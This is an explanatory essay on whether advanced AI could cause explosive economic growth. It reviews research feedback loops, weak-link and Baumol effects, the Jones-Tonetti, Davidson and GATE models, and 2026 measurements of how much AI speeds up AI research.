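Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. Davidson concluded that this is "plausible but far from certain" and put the probability that advanced AI would cause it this century at 10 percent or more. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson's estimate rises to about 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

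In the survey that Davidson discusses, every economist forecasting long-run growth was at least 90 percent sure that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But the survey gave them data only from 1900 onwards and did not mention advanced AI, and they rated their own expertise on the question at about 6 out of 10.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do almost all work, and call any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low. They think no single objection is likely to prevent it, but they rate five, including regulation and shortages of land, energy or capital, as only "unlikely" to do so. If each of the five had an independent 15 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, the probability that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.85^5, or 56 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu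 argue that the chances are not independent, because AI that could solve one of these problems could probably solve others. That makes explosive growth more likely than this calculation implies, but it also means that several obstacles could hold back growth at once if AI is less useful than they expect.

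## How growth changes when machines do research

When machines do all the work, the growth rate keeps rising only if the machines keep improving. The models described so far take that improvement as given, but AI could produce it. Better AI does more research, which yields better software and faster chips, and these make the next AI better still.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because ideas get harder to find, and the extra research from better AI may not be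 enough to offset that difficulty.

### Returns to research

The returns to research, r, are the number of times a technology doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all software research on a fixed number of chips, then doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. When r is above one, the added researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, and progress speeds up. When r is below one, progress slows down.

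For example, if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, a tenfold gain in software efficiency raises its growth rate by 47 percent when r is 1.2 and lowers it by 63 percent when r is 0.7.

Estimates of r differ widely between technologies. Bloom and colleagues' figure of 3.1 for the American economy implies an r of 1/3.1, or 0.32. They also found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled 4.2 times while density doubled about 21 times, so r for chips was about 5.

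Software is harder to pin down. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. Software efficiency has therefore tripled every year, and

r = ln 3 / ln(yearly growth factor of research effort)

If effort is measured by the number of researchers, and that number grew by 50 percent a year, r is 2.7. If effort is measured by computing power for experiments, and that grew as fast as the world's stock of AI computing power, which has doubled every seven months since 2022, r is 0.9. The choice of measure alone can determine whether r for software is above or below the threshold.

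Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures research effort by the number of human researchers and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* compares the software loop with two others, one in which AI improves chip technology and one in which it helps produce more chips. It estimates a probability of about 50 percent that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Chip production has the highest probability partly because a second factory can make the same chips as the first without any new ideas. But factories take years to build, so this loop would be the slowest to start.

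### Combining the loops

Several feedback loops can together produce explosive growth even if none is strong enough alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which several kinds of research feed into each other and into production. Better software and better chips both increase the supply of AI labour, which then works on software, chips, the technology of other industries, and ordinary goods and services. Higher output also pays for more chips, which creates an economic loop. Growth becomes explosive, in the theoretical sense, if the combined effect of the loops outweighs the growing difficulty of research.

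In a simplified version with rounded numbers, AI does a fraction f of the tasks in every sector, and the number of human workers stays constant. AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the efficiency of the software. If AI labour grows by 1 percent a year, total effort in each sector grows by f percent. The table traces the effect of that effort back to AI labour, assuming that r is 5 for chips, 1 for software and 0.32 for other technology, and that the labour share is 0.7.

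| Where AI labour works | Effect on the growth of AI labour, in percent a year |
|---|---|
| Chip research | 5 × f |
| Software research | 1 × f |
| Research for other industries | 0.32/0.7 × f = 0.46 × f |
| Producing goods and services | 1 × f |
| Total | 7.46 × f |

The last two rows work through output, because a richer economy buys more chips. If the total is above 1, the loop returns more growth than went into it, and growth keeps rising. This happens when f exceeds 1/7.46, or about 13 percent.

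Davidson and colleagues report the same threshold of 13 percent from their full model. The threshold is this low because of the research loops. Without the three research rows, the total would be just f, and the threshold would be full automation, as in the previous section.

Chip research supplies two thirds of the total, so the result depends heavily on chips continuing to improve as they have in the past. If r for chips were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 20 percent. Davidson and colleagues say that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final production. The rounded numbers above give a factor of five.

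Growth speeds up well before the threshold. If the human workforce grows at a steady rate, the stripped-down model gives:

| Tasks automated in every sector | Long-run output growth, compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 4 percent | 1.4 times |
| 8 percent | 2.3 times |
| 12 percent | 8.4 times |
| 13.4 percent or more | no steady rate |

Davidson and colleagues likewise find that automating 8 percent of tasks doubles long-run growth. The first 8 percentage points of automation therefore add less to growth than the next 4. Just past the threshold, though, output can still take many decades to reach infinity.

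### The six-year case

In the paper's most striking simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. In the stripped-down model, software contributes 1 and the other three rows contribute 0.05 × 6.46, or 0.32, for a total of 1.32. This is above the threshold, but only because r for software is 1. If r were 0.6, the total would be 0.92 and growth would settle down.

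The time is only six years because software already improves very fast. In the finite-time equation, a quantity reaches infinity after 1/((p − 1) × g) years, where g is its initial growth rate. Software that triples every year has a g of 1.1, so it takes about six years even with weak feedback (p = 1.15). With the same p, an economy that starts at 3 percent growth would take over 200 years.

The date at which modeled growth becomes infinite also depends on how well researchers can work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* starts from the usual practice of inferring r from past growth. But r combines how much faster a larger group of researchers works with how quickly ideas get harder to find. A million AI researchers who all start today may duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results. Suppose r is 1.5 and software starts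 out tripling every year. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, software reaches infinity in 2.7 years. If it raises the pace by only 23 percent, with the same r, it takes nine years.

### Tasks that AI can't do yet

All of these thresholds assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, so enough AI work can always make up for scarce human work. Jones and Tonetti's weak-links argument is the main challenge to this assumption. If the elasticity is below one, abundant AI labour adds less and less to output, and the feedback loop weakens as it runs. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but reply that AI can also take over new tasks, and that explosive growth remains possible if it does so fast enough.

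Suppose the elasticity is one half and the economy is exactly at the threshold, with 13 percent of tasks automated. If AI labour grows tenfold but AI does no new tasks, a further 1 percent of AI labour raises output by only about 0.015 percent, down from 0.13. To keep the loop at its original strength, AI would have to do 33 percent of tasks after the tenfold increase, 61 percent after a hundredfold increase, and 83 percent after a thousandfold increase. The reply is correct, but it requires automation to keep rising quickly, and an economy that crosses 13 percent could still fall behind a few years later.

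### Computing power for experiments

Within AI research, the most obvious bottleneck is computing power. AI systems that do research run on chips, and so do the experiments that test their ideas. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which AI improves itself and only computing power limits the pace.

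That limit could stop a software explosion. Suppose r would be 1.2 if experiments grew in step with the number of researchers, but the number of chips is fixed. If experiments count for half of research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 41 percent. The effective r falls to 0.6, and progress slows. With an elasticity of one half between researchers and experiments, unlimited AI labour could at most double research effort.

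Better software partly loosens the limit, because a laboratory can run the same experiment on fewer chips. But researchers still have to check whether an idea that works in a small model also works in the largest ones.

Evidence from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that computing power is already scarce. In August 2026, new security rules cut the computing power used for experiments with OpenAI's Astra models by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved about 85 percent of the freed computing power to work on other models, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

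For its *Research acceleration* update of November 2026, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. These answers suggest that the researchers valued the agents highly, and that they were somewhat more reluctant to lose computing power than the same share of staff.

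Forecasters disagree about how much overall AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. It estimates that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies about eight times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it then observed, which Redwood Research takes to mean working about forty times as fast.

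### The time each cycle takes

Ord objects to the mathematics of explosive growth. Developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help build its successor, but the usual equations treat feedback as continuous, as if every improvement in AI immediately sped up the next. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time, and shows that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

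In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a loop that does meet this condition. Suppose AI does the work of doubling the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If every cycle took two years instead, only two would fit into four years, and the result would be finite however much each one improved AI.

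A minimum cycle time prevents AI capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose each cycle doubles capability, the first takes 12 months, and each later cycle is 20 percent shorter than the one before. With no minimum, capability becomes infinite after 60 months. If no cycle can take less than three months, capability after 60 months is about 2,000 times its starting level and keeps doubling every three months.

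Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Developers can improve the software tools around a model in seconds, but a better method of training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The quickest loops probably run out of improvements soon, because they change little of the whole system. Ord therefore expects rising growth rates as AI replaces human researchers, followed by very fast but steady growth, and finally a plateau.

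This weakens the case for the six-year date, but not for rapid progress. Ord notes that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI research into each year. The outcome also becomes much harder to predict. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on how the loop behaves at every later stage, so a few years of measurements can't establish it.

### What laboratories measured in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises.

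The 26 percent is not comparable with the 13 percent threshold, because a task that still needs a supervisor isn't fully automated and the threshold applies to every sector, including chip research and ordinary production. If AI did 26 percent of software research and nothing elsewhere, the total in the stripped-down model would be 0.26, about a quarter of what explosive growth requires. The index itself is also uncertain. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

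OpenAI instead measured how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that the share finished without help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

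Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. As agents take over the easier work, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

Coming up with new ideas is one such task. Infobae reports that the researchers who ran the main stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an August 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, tested agents on research questions that experts had already spent months answering. The test covered only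 two papers, the reviewers knew that AI had written the results, and its authors acknowledge that their known scepticism could have influenced the work.

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

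Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A twelvefold gain should make progress about 2.9 times as fast if Redwood Research's guess is right, or about 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate. The measured speedup of 1.9 times falls between the two, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the productivity gain was smaller for most of the year.

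METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by arguing that the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up research but said it was hard to say how much.

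A twofold speed-up on a benchmark index also has no fixed meaning. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a steady pace on the usual rating scale. That scale is logarithmic, so their odds of winning have grown exponentially. Economists can't convert either measure into output without knowing what people would pay for the improvement.

### From faster research to faster growth

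AI research could speed up a great deal while economic growth barely changes. The growth models that Ord examines measure AI by its computational efficiency, so explosive growth in these models means a rapid increase in the amount of AI labour, which need not make AI better at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not help much with problems whose answers can't be checked this way.

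How much this labour adds to output depends on how many of the economy's tasks AI can do. Suppose AI labour grows tenfold every year, but AI can do only 5 percent of tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, output grows by about 12 percent a year, an extraordinary rate. If the elasticity is one half, output rises by about 5 percent in total, even if AI labour becomes infinite. This one-time gain is about as large as two and a half years of ordinary American growth in output per person.

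Limits on spending could also slow the loop. A stock of computing power that doubles every seven months grows far faster than the economy. Cheaper chips account for part of this growth, but AI companies have also spent a rising share of the economy's resources on chips, and that share can't rise forever. After it levels off, spending on chips can grow only as fast as output. The economic loop in Davidson and colleagues' model would then depend on AI raising output across the economy, in factories, hospitals and building sites as well as in AI laboratories.

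## How tasks that still need people limit growth

A hospital or a building site depends on many tasks, and a shortfall in any essential one holds back the rest. Economists use the term "weak links" for essential tasks that improve slowly. Michael Kremer built an early model of them in 1993 and called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

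A desktop computer, for example, has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but Jones points out that its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones expects weak links to delay the benefits of AI and possibly to speed up its harms. Output rises quickly only after most links have improved, while an attacker needs to break only one. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system long before it made the country much richer.

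### Baumol's cost disease

A haircut takes about as long today as it did in 1950. Barbers' pay has risen anyway, because barbers would otherwise have left for industries where productivity and wages were rising. Haircuts have so become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

How much the tasks that still need people slow growth depends on the elasticity of substitution (e). Suppose output needs two equally important tasks and e is 0.3. Productivity rises by 5 percent a year in one task and never improves in the other. Once the improving task becomes q times as productive as at the start, buyers spend q^(−(1−e)) times as much on it as on the other task. Total output grows at 5 percent multiplied by the improving task's share of spending.

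| Year | Productivity of the improving task | Its share of spending | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 25 | 3.4 | 30 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 50 | 11 | 15 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 100 | 132 | 3 percent | 0.2 percent |

Technology improves at the same pace for the whole century, yet growth falls almost to zero because people spend less and less of their money on what is improving. If e were above one, buyers would shift their spending towards the cheaper task and growth would speed up.

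Spending on computers has followed the pattern in the table. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that the share of American business income paid for the use of information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computers spread widely in those years, but their price fell faster than their use grew.

The economy can escape Baumol's cost disease if machines keep taking over tasks that people used to do. Each newly automated task increases the share of the economy that improves quickly, while falling prices reduce that share. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia model machines that get better at a task as they collect data on it. They find that when tasks are poor or only weak substitutes for one another, the spread of automation to new tasks outweighs the Baumol effect, and capital's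 share of income rises.

### Making some tasks infinitely productive

Jones and Tonetti derive a simple upper limit on what AI could add to output by improving a fixed set of tasks. Let X be the output of those tasks, Z the output of all the others, and r = (e − 1)/e, which is negative when e is below one. Total output Y satisfies

Y^r = aX^r + bZ^r

where a and b measure how important each group is. If s is the first group's share of total costs, the other group's share is 1 − s, and in a competitive economy this equals bZ^r / Y^r. Now let AI make the first group infinitely productive. Because r is negative, X^r falls to zero, and the new level of output Y' satisfies

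Y'^r = bZ^r = (1 − s) × Y^r

Taking the power 1/r of both sides gives the gain:

Y'/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(e/(1 − e))

The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Share of costs made infinitely productive | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95 percent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only 1 or 2 percent unless e is much higher than Jones and Tonetti think. For cognitive work, they suppose that half of all wages go to jobs that AI could do at a computer. Wages are about two thirds of GDP, which makes s one third. With e at 0.3 the gain is 19 percent. (The paper's March draft prints 18, but Conversable Economist reports 19 from Jones's published essay.)

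A gain of 19 percent from infinite productivity in a third of the economy seems absurdly small. It is this small partly because the formula holds everything else fixed, which leaves the displaced workers idle. If all of them moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, those jobs would have twice as many workers, and output would rise by 48 percent. With e at 0.5, output would double instead of rising by half.

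*Comment on Barnett 2025* describes a rival estimate that Barnett based on how easily firms replaced office work with remote work during the Covid pandemic. If e is 0.5, Barnett calculates that output becomes 1.5 to 3 times as large, depending on how many workers change jobs. If e is 10, a thousandfold increase in remote workers makes output 300 times as large. The pandemic is weak evidence for the higher value because the same people did their jobs from a different place, which doesn't show that a company could replace its electricians with more programmers.

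Weak links can also raise the pay of the people who remain. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the many parts of their job besides reading scans. He expects pay to fall in jobs where AI takes over every task, such as driving for Uber.

### How much past growth came from automation

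To put numbers on the future, Jones and Tonetti first estimate what automation did in the past. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine costs no more than the worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while a person at the same task improves slowly. In words,

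TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

where baseline growth covers people getting better at their tasks and everything unrelated to machines.

Official statistics don't measure how fast machines or people improve at particular tasks, so Jones and Tonetti estimate these rates indirectly. Between 1950 and 2023, labour productivity in American private business, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. Automation contributed to that growth by concentrating the same workers on fewer tasks. This effect equals the automation rate (the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year) divided by 1 − e. Jones and Tonetti put the automation rate at 1.7 percent and e at 0.3, so concentration accounts for 1.7/0.7 = 2.4 points a year, which leaves a baseline of −0.1 points a year.

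TFP actually grew by 1.2 percent a year, so machines must account for the remaining 1.3 points. Capital received 35 percent of income on average, and dividing 1.3 points by 0.35 implies that machines improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people (calculated from unrounded figures). This is a lower limit if firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour. Jones and Tonetti think they do, because tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines.

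Official TFP figures already subtract the effects of education, so a baseline of about zero is consistent with seventy years of better schooling. Jones and Tonetti suspect that a graduate today without a computer would be hardly any better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken over another task. TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. Without new automation to counter Baumol's disease, the tasks already automated would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, compared with an actual 42 percent in 2023, and further improvement in machines would have made almost no difference.

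In farming, stopping automation in 1950 would have removed only 28 percent of TFP growth. In other industries, stopping it in 1987 would have removed 57 percent in car making, 50 percent in both retail and software, and 20 percent in computer manufacturing. The loss is so small in computer manufacturing because productivity there grew extremely fast even on the baseline.

The 87 percent figure assumes that engineers would have improved the old machines just as quickly. They would have had little reason to keep improving machines for tasks that already cost almost nothing, so the true loss could have been larger. It could also have been smaller if engineers had found other ways to raise productivity.

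### Two simulations of the future

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly. Better machines take over more tasks, in research as well as production, and the extra output pays for more research. They run two versions of the model. One assumes that past patterns in American business continue. The other assumes that every machine in the economy improves as fast as machines did in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

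Each version has three possible endings. In the baseline, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the second, machines eventually take over every task, and in the third, people permanently keep 3 percent of tasks.

| | Past patterns | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per person at the start (2020) | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent by 2075 | 6.1 percent in 2030, 9.6 percent in 2040 |
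| Income per person compared with steady 2 percent growth | 13 percent higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| If machines take over every task | Infinite in about two centuries | Infinite before 2060 |

If past patterns hold, growth rises slowly for about 75 years in all three endings, and during that time nobody could tell from the statistics whether the economy was heading for infinite output or stagnation. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, reports their hope that this delay would give people time to deal with inequality and the dangers of AI.

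In the fast version, the outcomes diverge by the 2050s. If machines take over every task, or if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, income becomes infinite. If people keep 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set by judgement at 0.5 percent a year.

The fast version starts with 4.2 percent growth in 2020, about twice the actual American rate, so its dates were already wrong when the paper appeared. It is more useful to count the years from whenever such a break begins. Growth then approaches 10 percent after about twenty years and explodes after about forty.

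Jones is less sceptical about AI than these results might suggest. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2025) called continued growth of 2 percent the worst case and predicted profound changes over the next 25 years. By May 2026, Jones was summing up the simulations by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly".

### Measuring automation with a language model

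The automation rate of 1.7 percent is the weakest number in the exercise. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to read the history of each industry, but instead they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate what percentage of each task machines did in each decade. Averaging the estimates gave automated shares for American business of 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

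It is hard to know what evidence could support a figure for how far firms had automated, say, warehouse stocktaking in 1957. A language model will still produce one, and its training data surely includes many accounts of steady mechanisation, which would push its estimates towards a smooth rise. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. That would measure how consistent the answers are, but not whether they are accurate. To test accuracy, historians would need to check a sample of tasks against factory records and occupational surveys.

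A moderate error in the automation rate would overturn the main findings, including the claim that past growth came mainly from moving tasks to fast-improving machines. When Jones and Tonetti halve the rate, the baseline rises from −0.1 to 1.1 percent a year, which is nearly all of TFP growth. The gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and in the software industry the gap becomes negative.

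The long-run forecast is just as sensitive. Jones and Tonetti reduce the strength of the feedback loop in their baseline ending to one number, F, which is approximately

F = (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − e)) / growth of total output

If F is below one, output per person eventually grows at F/(1 − F) times the rate of population growth. If F is above one, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Based on past patterns, F is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 0.98, and the exact value in the model is 0.95. With F at 0.95 and population growing at 1 percent a year, output per person would eventually grow at 19 percent a year, although the economy would need well over a century to get near that rate.

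If the automation rate were 1.9 percent instead of the measured 1.7, with everything else unchanged, F would be 1.07 by the approximation, and output would eventually explode. At half the measured rate, F would be 0.57 and long-run growth would be 1.3 percent. Determining which outcome is more likely would require far better data than a language model's estimates.

### A fixed list of tasks

Jones and Tonetti asked only for tasks that people did in 1950 and that people or machines still do today, which excludes entering data into a spreadsheet. They treat new technology as a better way to do an old task, so a satellite-guided tractor is a new way to till the soil. In their model, adding a new essential task could even lower output, because that task might be a weak link.

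This choice probably makes automation look faster than it was. Many new tasks since 1950 have gone to people, such as writing software and running websites. Including them would raise the share of human work in 2023 and lower the automation rate, which would move the results towards the halved case above.

A forecast based on a fixed list of tasks may err in the opposite direction, because an economy can sometimes get rid of a weak link without automating it. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. A drug that prevented dementia would remove most of that work.

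Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a related objection. In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, but real companies would have strong reasons to direct their research at the bottlenecks, because the profits would be there. Farboodi, Koh and Xia similarly find that firms in their model put extra capital into the tasks for which they have little data.

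Coey also notes that the model treats all ideas alike, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves tractors. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that investors could expand. Coey admits that such additions are much easier to suggest than to build into a working model. The models of AI research in the previous section include both features but leave out weak links.

### Evidence on the elasticity

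No one has measured the elasticity of substitution between tasks across the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital. Gechert and colleagues reviewed those studies and found an average of 0.3, while more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These figures include cases where a firm responds to higher wages by automating another task. Substitution would be harder if the set of automated tasks were fixed, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits and choose 0.3.

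That reasoning is sound within the model, but the upper limits still allow large gains. Infinitely productive cognitive work raises output by 19 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, and multiplies it by 2.6 if the elasticity is 0.7. The elasticity estimates also come from fairly small changes in wages and machine prices. If AI made legal advice almost free, people might find uses for it that couldn't be predicted from past price changes, or they might quickly have all the advice they wanted.

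The falling share of income paid to computers is better evidence for a low elasticity, because their price fell enormously. But computers mostly needed a person to operate them. An AI agent that also did the operator's work would substitute for the scarce input, and we can't infer from the history of computers how much people would spend on such an agent.

Jones and Tonetti are still revising their numbers. Their January draft put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more a year, and their March draft put it at 3 or more. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a July blog post, reports that a newer draft uses an elasticity of 0.2. In Jones's May slides, growth in the fast scenario reaches 13 percent in 2040, up from 9.6 percent in the March draft, while growth in the scenario based on past patterns changes by only about a tenth of a point.

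### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's model but expects faster automation, and therefore growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. AI systems began to learn skills that transfer between tasks about a decade ago, and data that end between 2017 and 2023 would hardly reflect this. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical worker at general physical labour by around 2030, whereas the slow version of the model implies the 2040s or later.

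If e is 0.3, growth of 30 percent would require machines to take over about 21 percent of the remaining human tasks every year (0.21/0.7 = 0.30), twelve times the past rate. Factories would also have to build machines fast enough to keep up with that rate.

A large break with the past is now easy to believe for cognitive work. AI systems are completing longer and longer tasks on benchmarks, and software's automation rate was already above 4 percent a year in the latest data. Bayesian Investor extends the trend to physical work, arguing mainly that robots now lack hardware and training data, not new insights. That may be right, but hardware has delayed physical automation before. Jones mentions self-driving cars, which completed a US Defense Department desert race in 2005 and are still spreading more than twenty years later.

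Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve people, but expects energy to be one of the next bottlenecks. If so, a low elasticity would still matter, because it would make energy hard to replace.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

The research group Epoch AI built an economic model, described in *GATE* (2025), in which spending on chips and algorithms increases what AI can do, AI then takes over tasks, and investors respond. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that weak links slowed growth in this model much less than they had expected. In the model, world output grew by more than 20 percent a year once AI could do 30 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent once it could do 50 to 70 percent.

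Growth in the model was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, even with three obstacles added to slow it. AI developers received only part of the value of their research, investors doubted how much work AI would ever be able to do, and displaced workers could not change jobs.

Both GATE and the Jones and Tonetti model treat tasks as poor substitutes for one another, so their theories differ less than their results suggest. GATE's elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's. The other large difference is the pace of automation. GATE calculates it from investment in computing power, which investors choose freely, while Jones and Tonetti start from the historical pace and fix investment at 20 percent of output.

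A simplified calculation separates the two. Suppose AI takes over 30 percent of the tasks that people now do, becomes unlimited in those tasks, and the displaced workers all move to the rest. Effective labour then rises by a factor of (1/0.7)^(1/(1−e)), which is 1.7 when e is 0.3 and 2.4 when e is 0.6. If other capital keeps up, output rises by the same factor. Yearly growth from this source would be:

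| Time taken to automate 30 percent of remaining tasks | e = 0.3 | e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 years (a rate of 1.7 percent a year) | 2.5 percent | 4.3 percent |
| 5 years | 11 percent | 20 percent |

Growth less than doubles when the elasticity doubles, but it more than quadruples when automation is four times as fast. The pace of automation therefore explains more of the disagreement than the strength of the weak links. The table also shows a limit on GATE's result, because growth of 20 percent a year uses up the whole gain in five years. For the boom to continue, AI has to keep taking over new tasks.

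Growth in GATE is fast because investment is huge. In its standard run, the best level of investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The largest commitment that Potlogea and Ho mention for comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, was $500 billion. With the first two obstacles switched on, the best level was still 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest that actual investment may be lower because of regulation, fear of taxes on AI profits or ordinary caution, or because investors see something the model leaves out.

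The standard run also predicted that the world economy would grow by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. They present the model as a source of broad insights, not exact forecasts. Even so, a model that overstates investment this much will also overstate the speed of automation, and its result depends on that speed. GATE leaves out the time firms need to adopt new technology and the robots that physical work requires. It also leaves out TFP growth, which would raise its forecasts.

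A direct count of how many tasks firms hand over to AI each year, weighted by what those tasks cost, could improve both models. A rate near 2 percent of the remaining tasks would favour Jones and Tonetti's slow version, and a rate near 10 percent would make GATE's results plausible.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus proposed a different test, which is to check whether some statistics are already moving as they should if the economy is approaching what he calls a singularity, in which growth becomes extremely fast because machines replace labour. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists six indicators from the version of the test he published in 2021. They include an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, faster productivity growth, a rising capital share of income, a rising ratio of capital to output, and a rising share of income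 for information technology.

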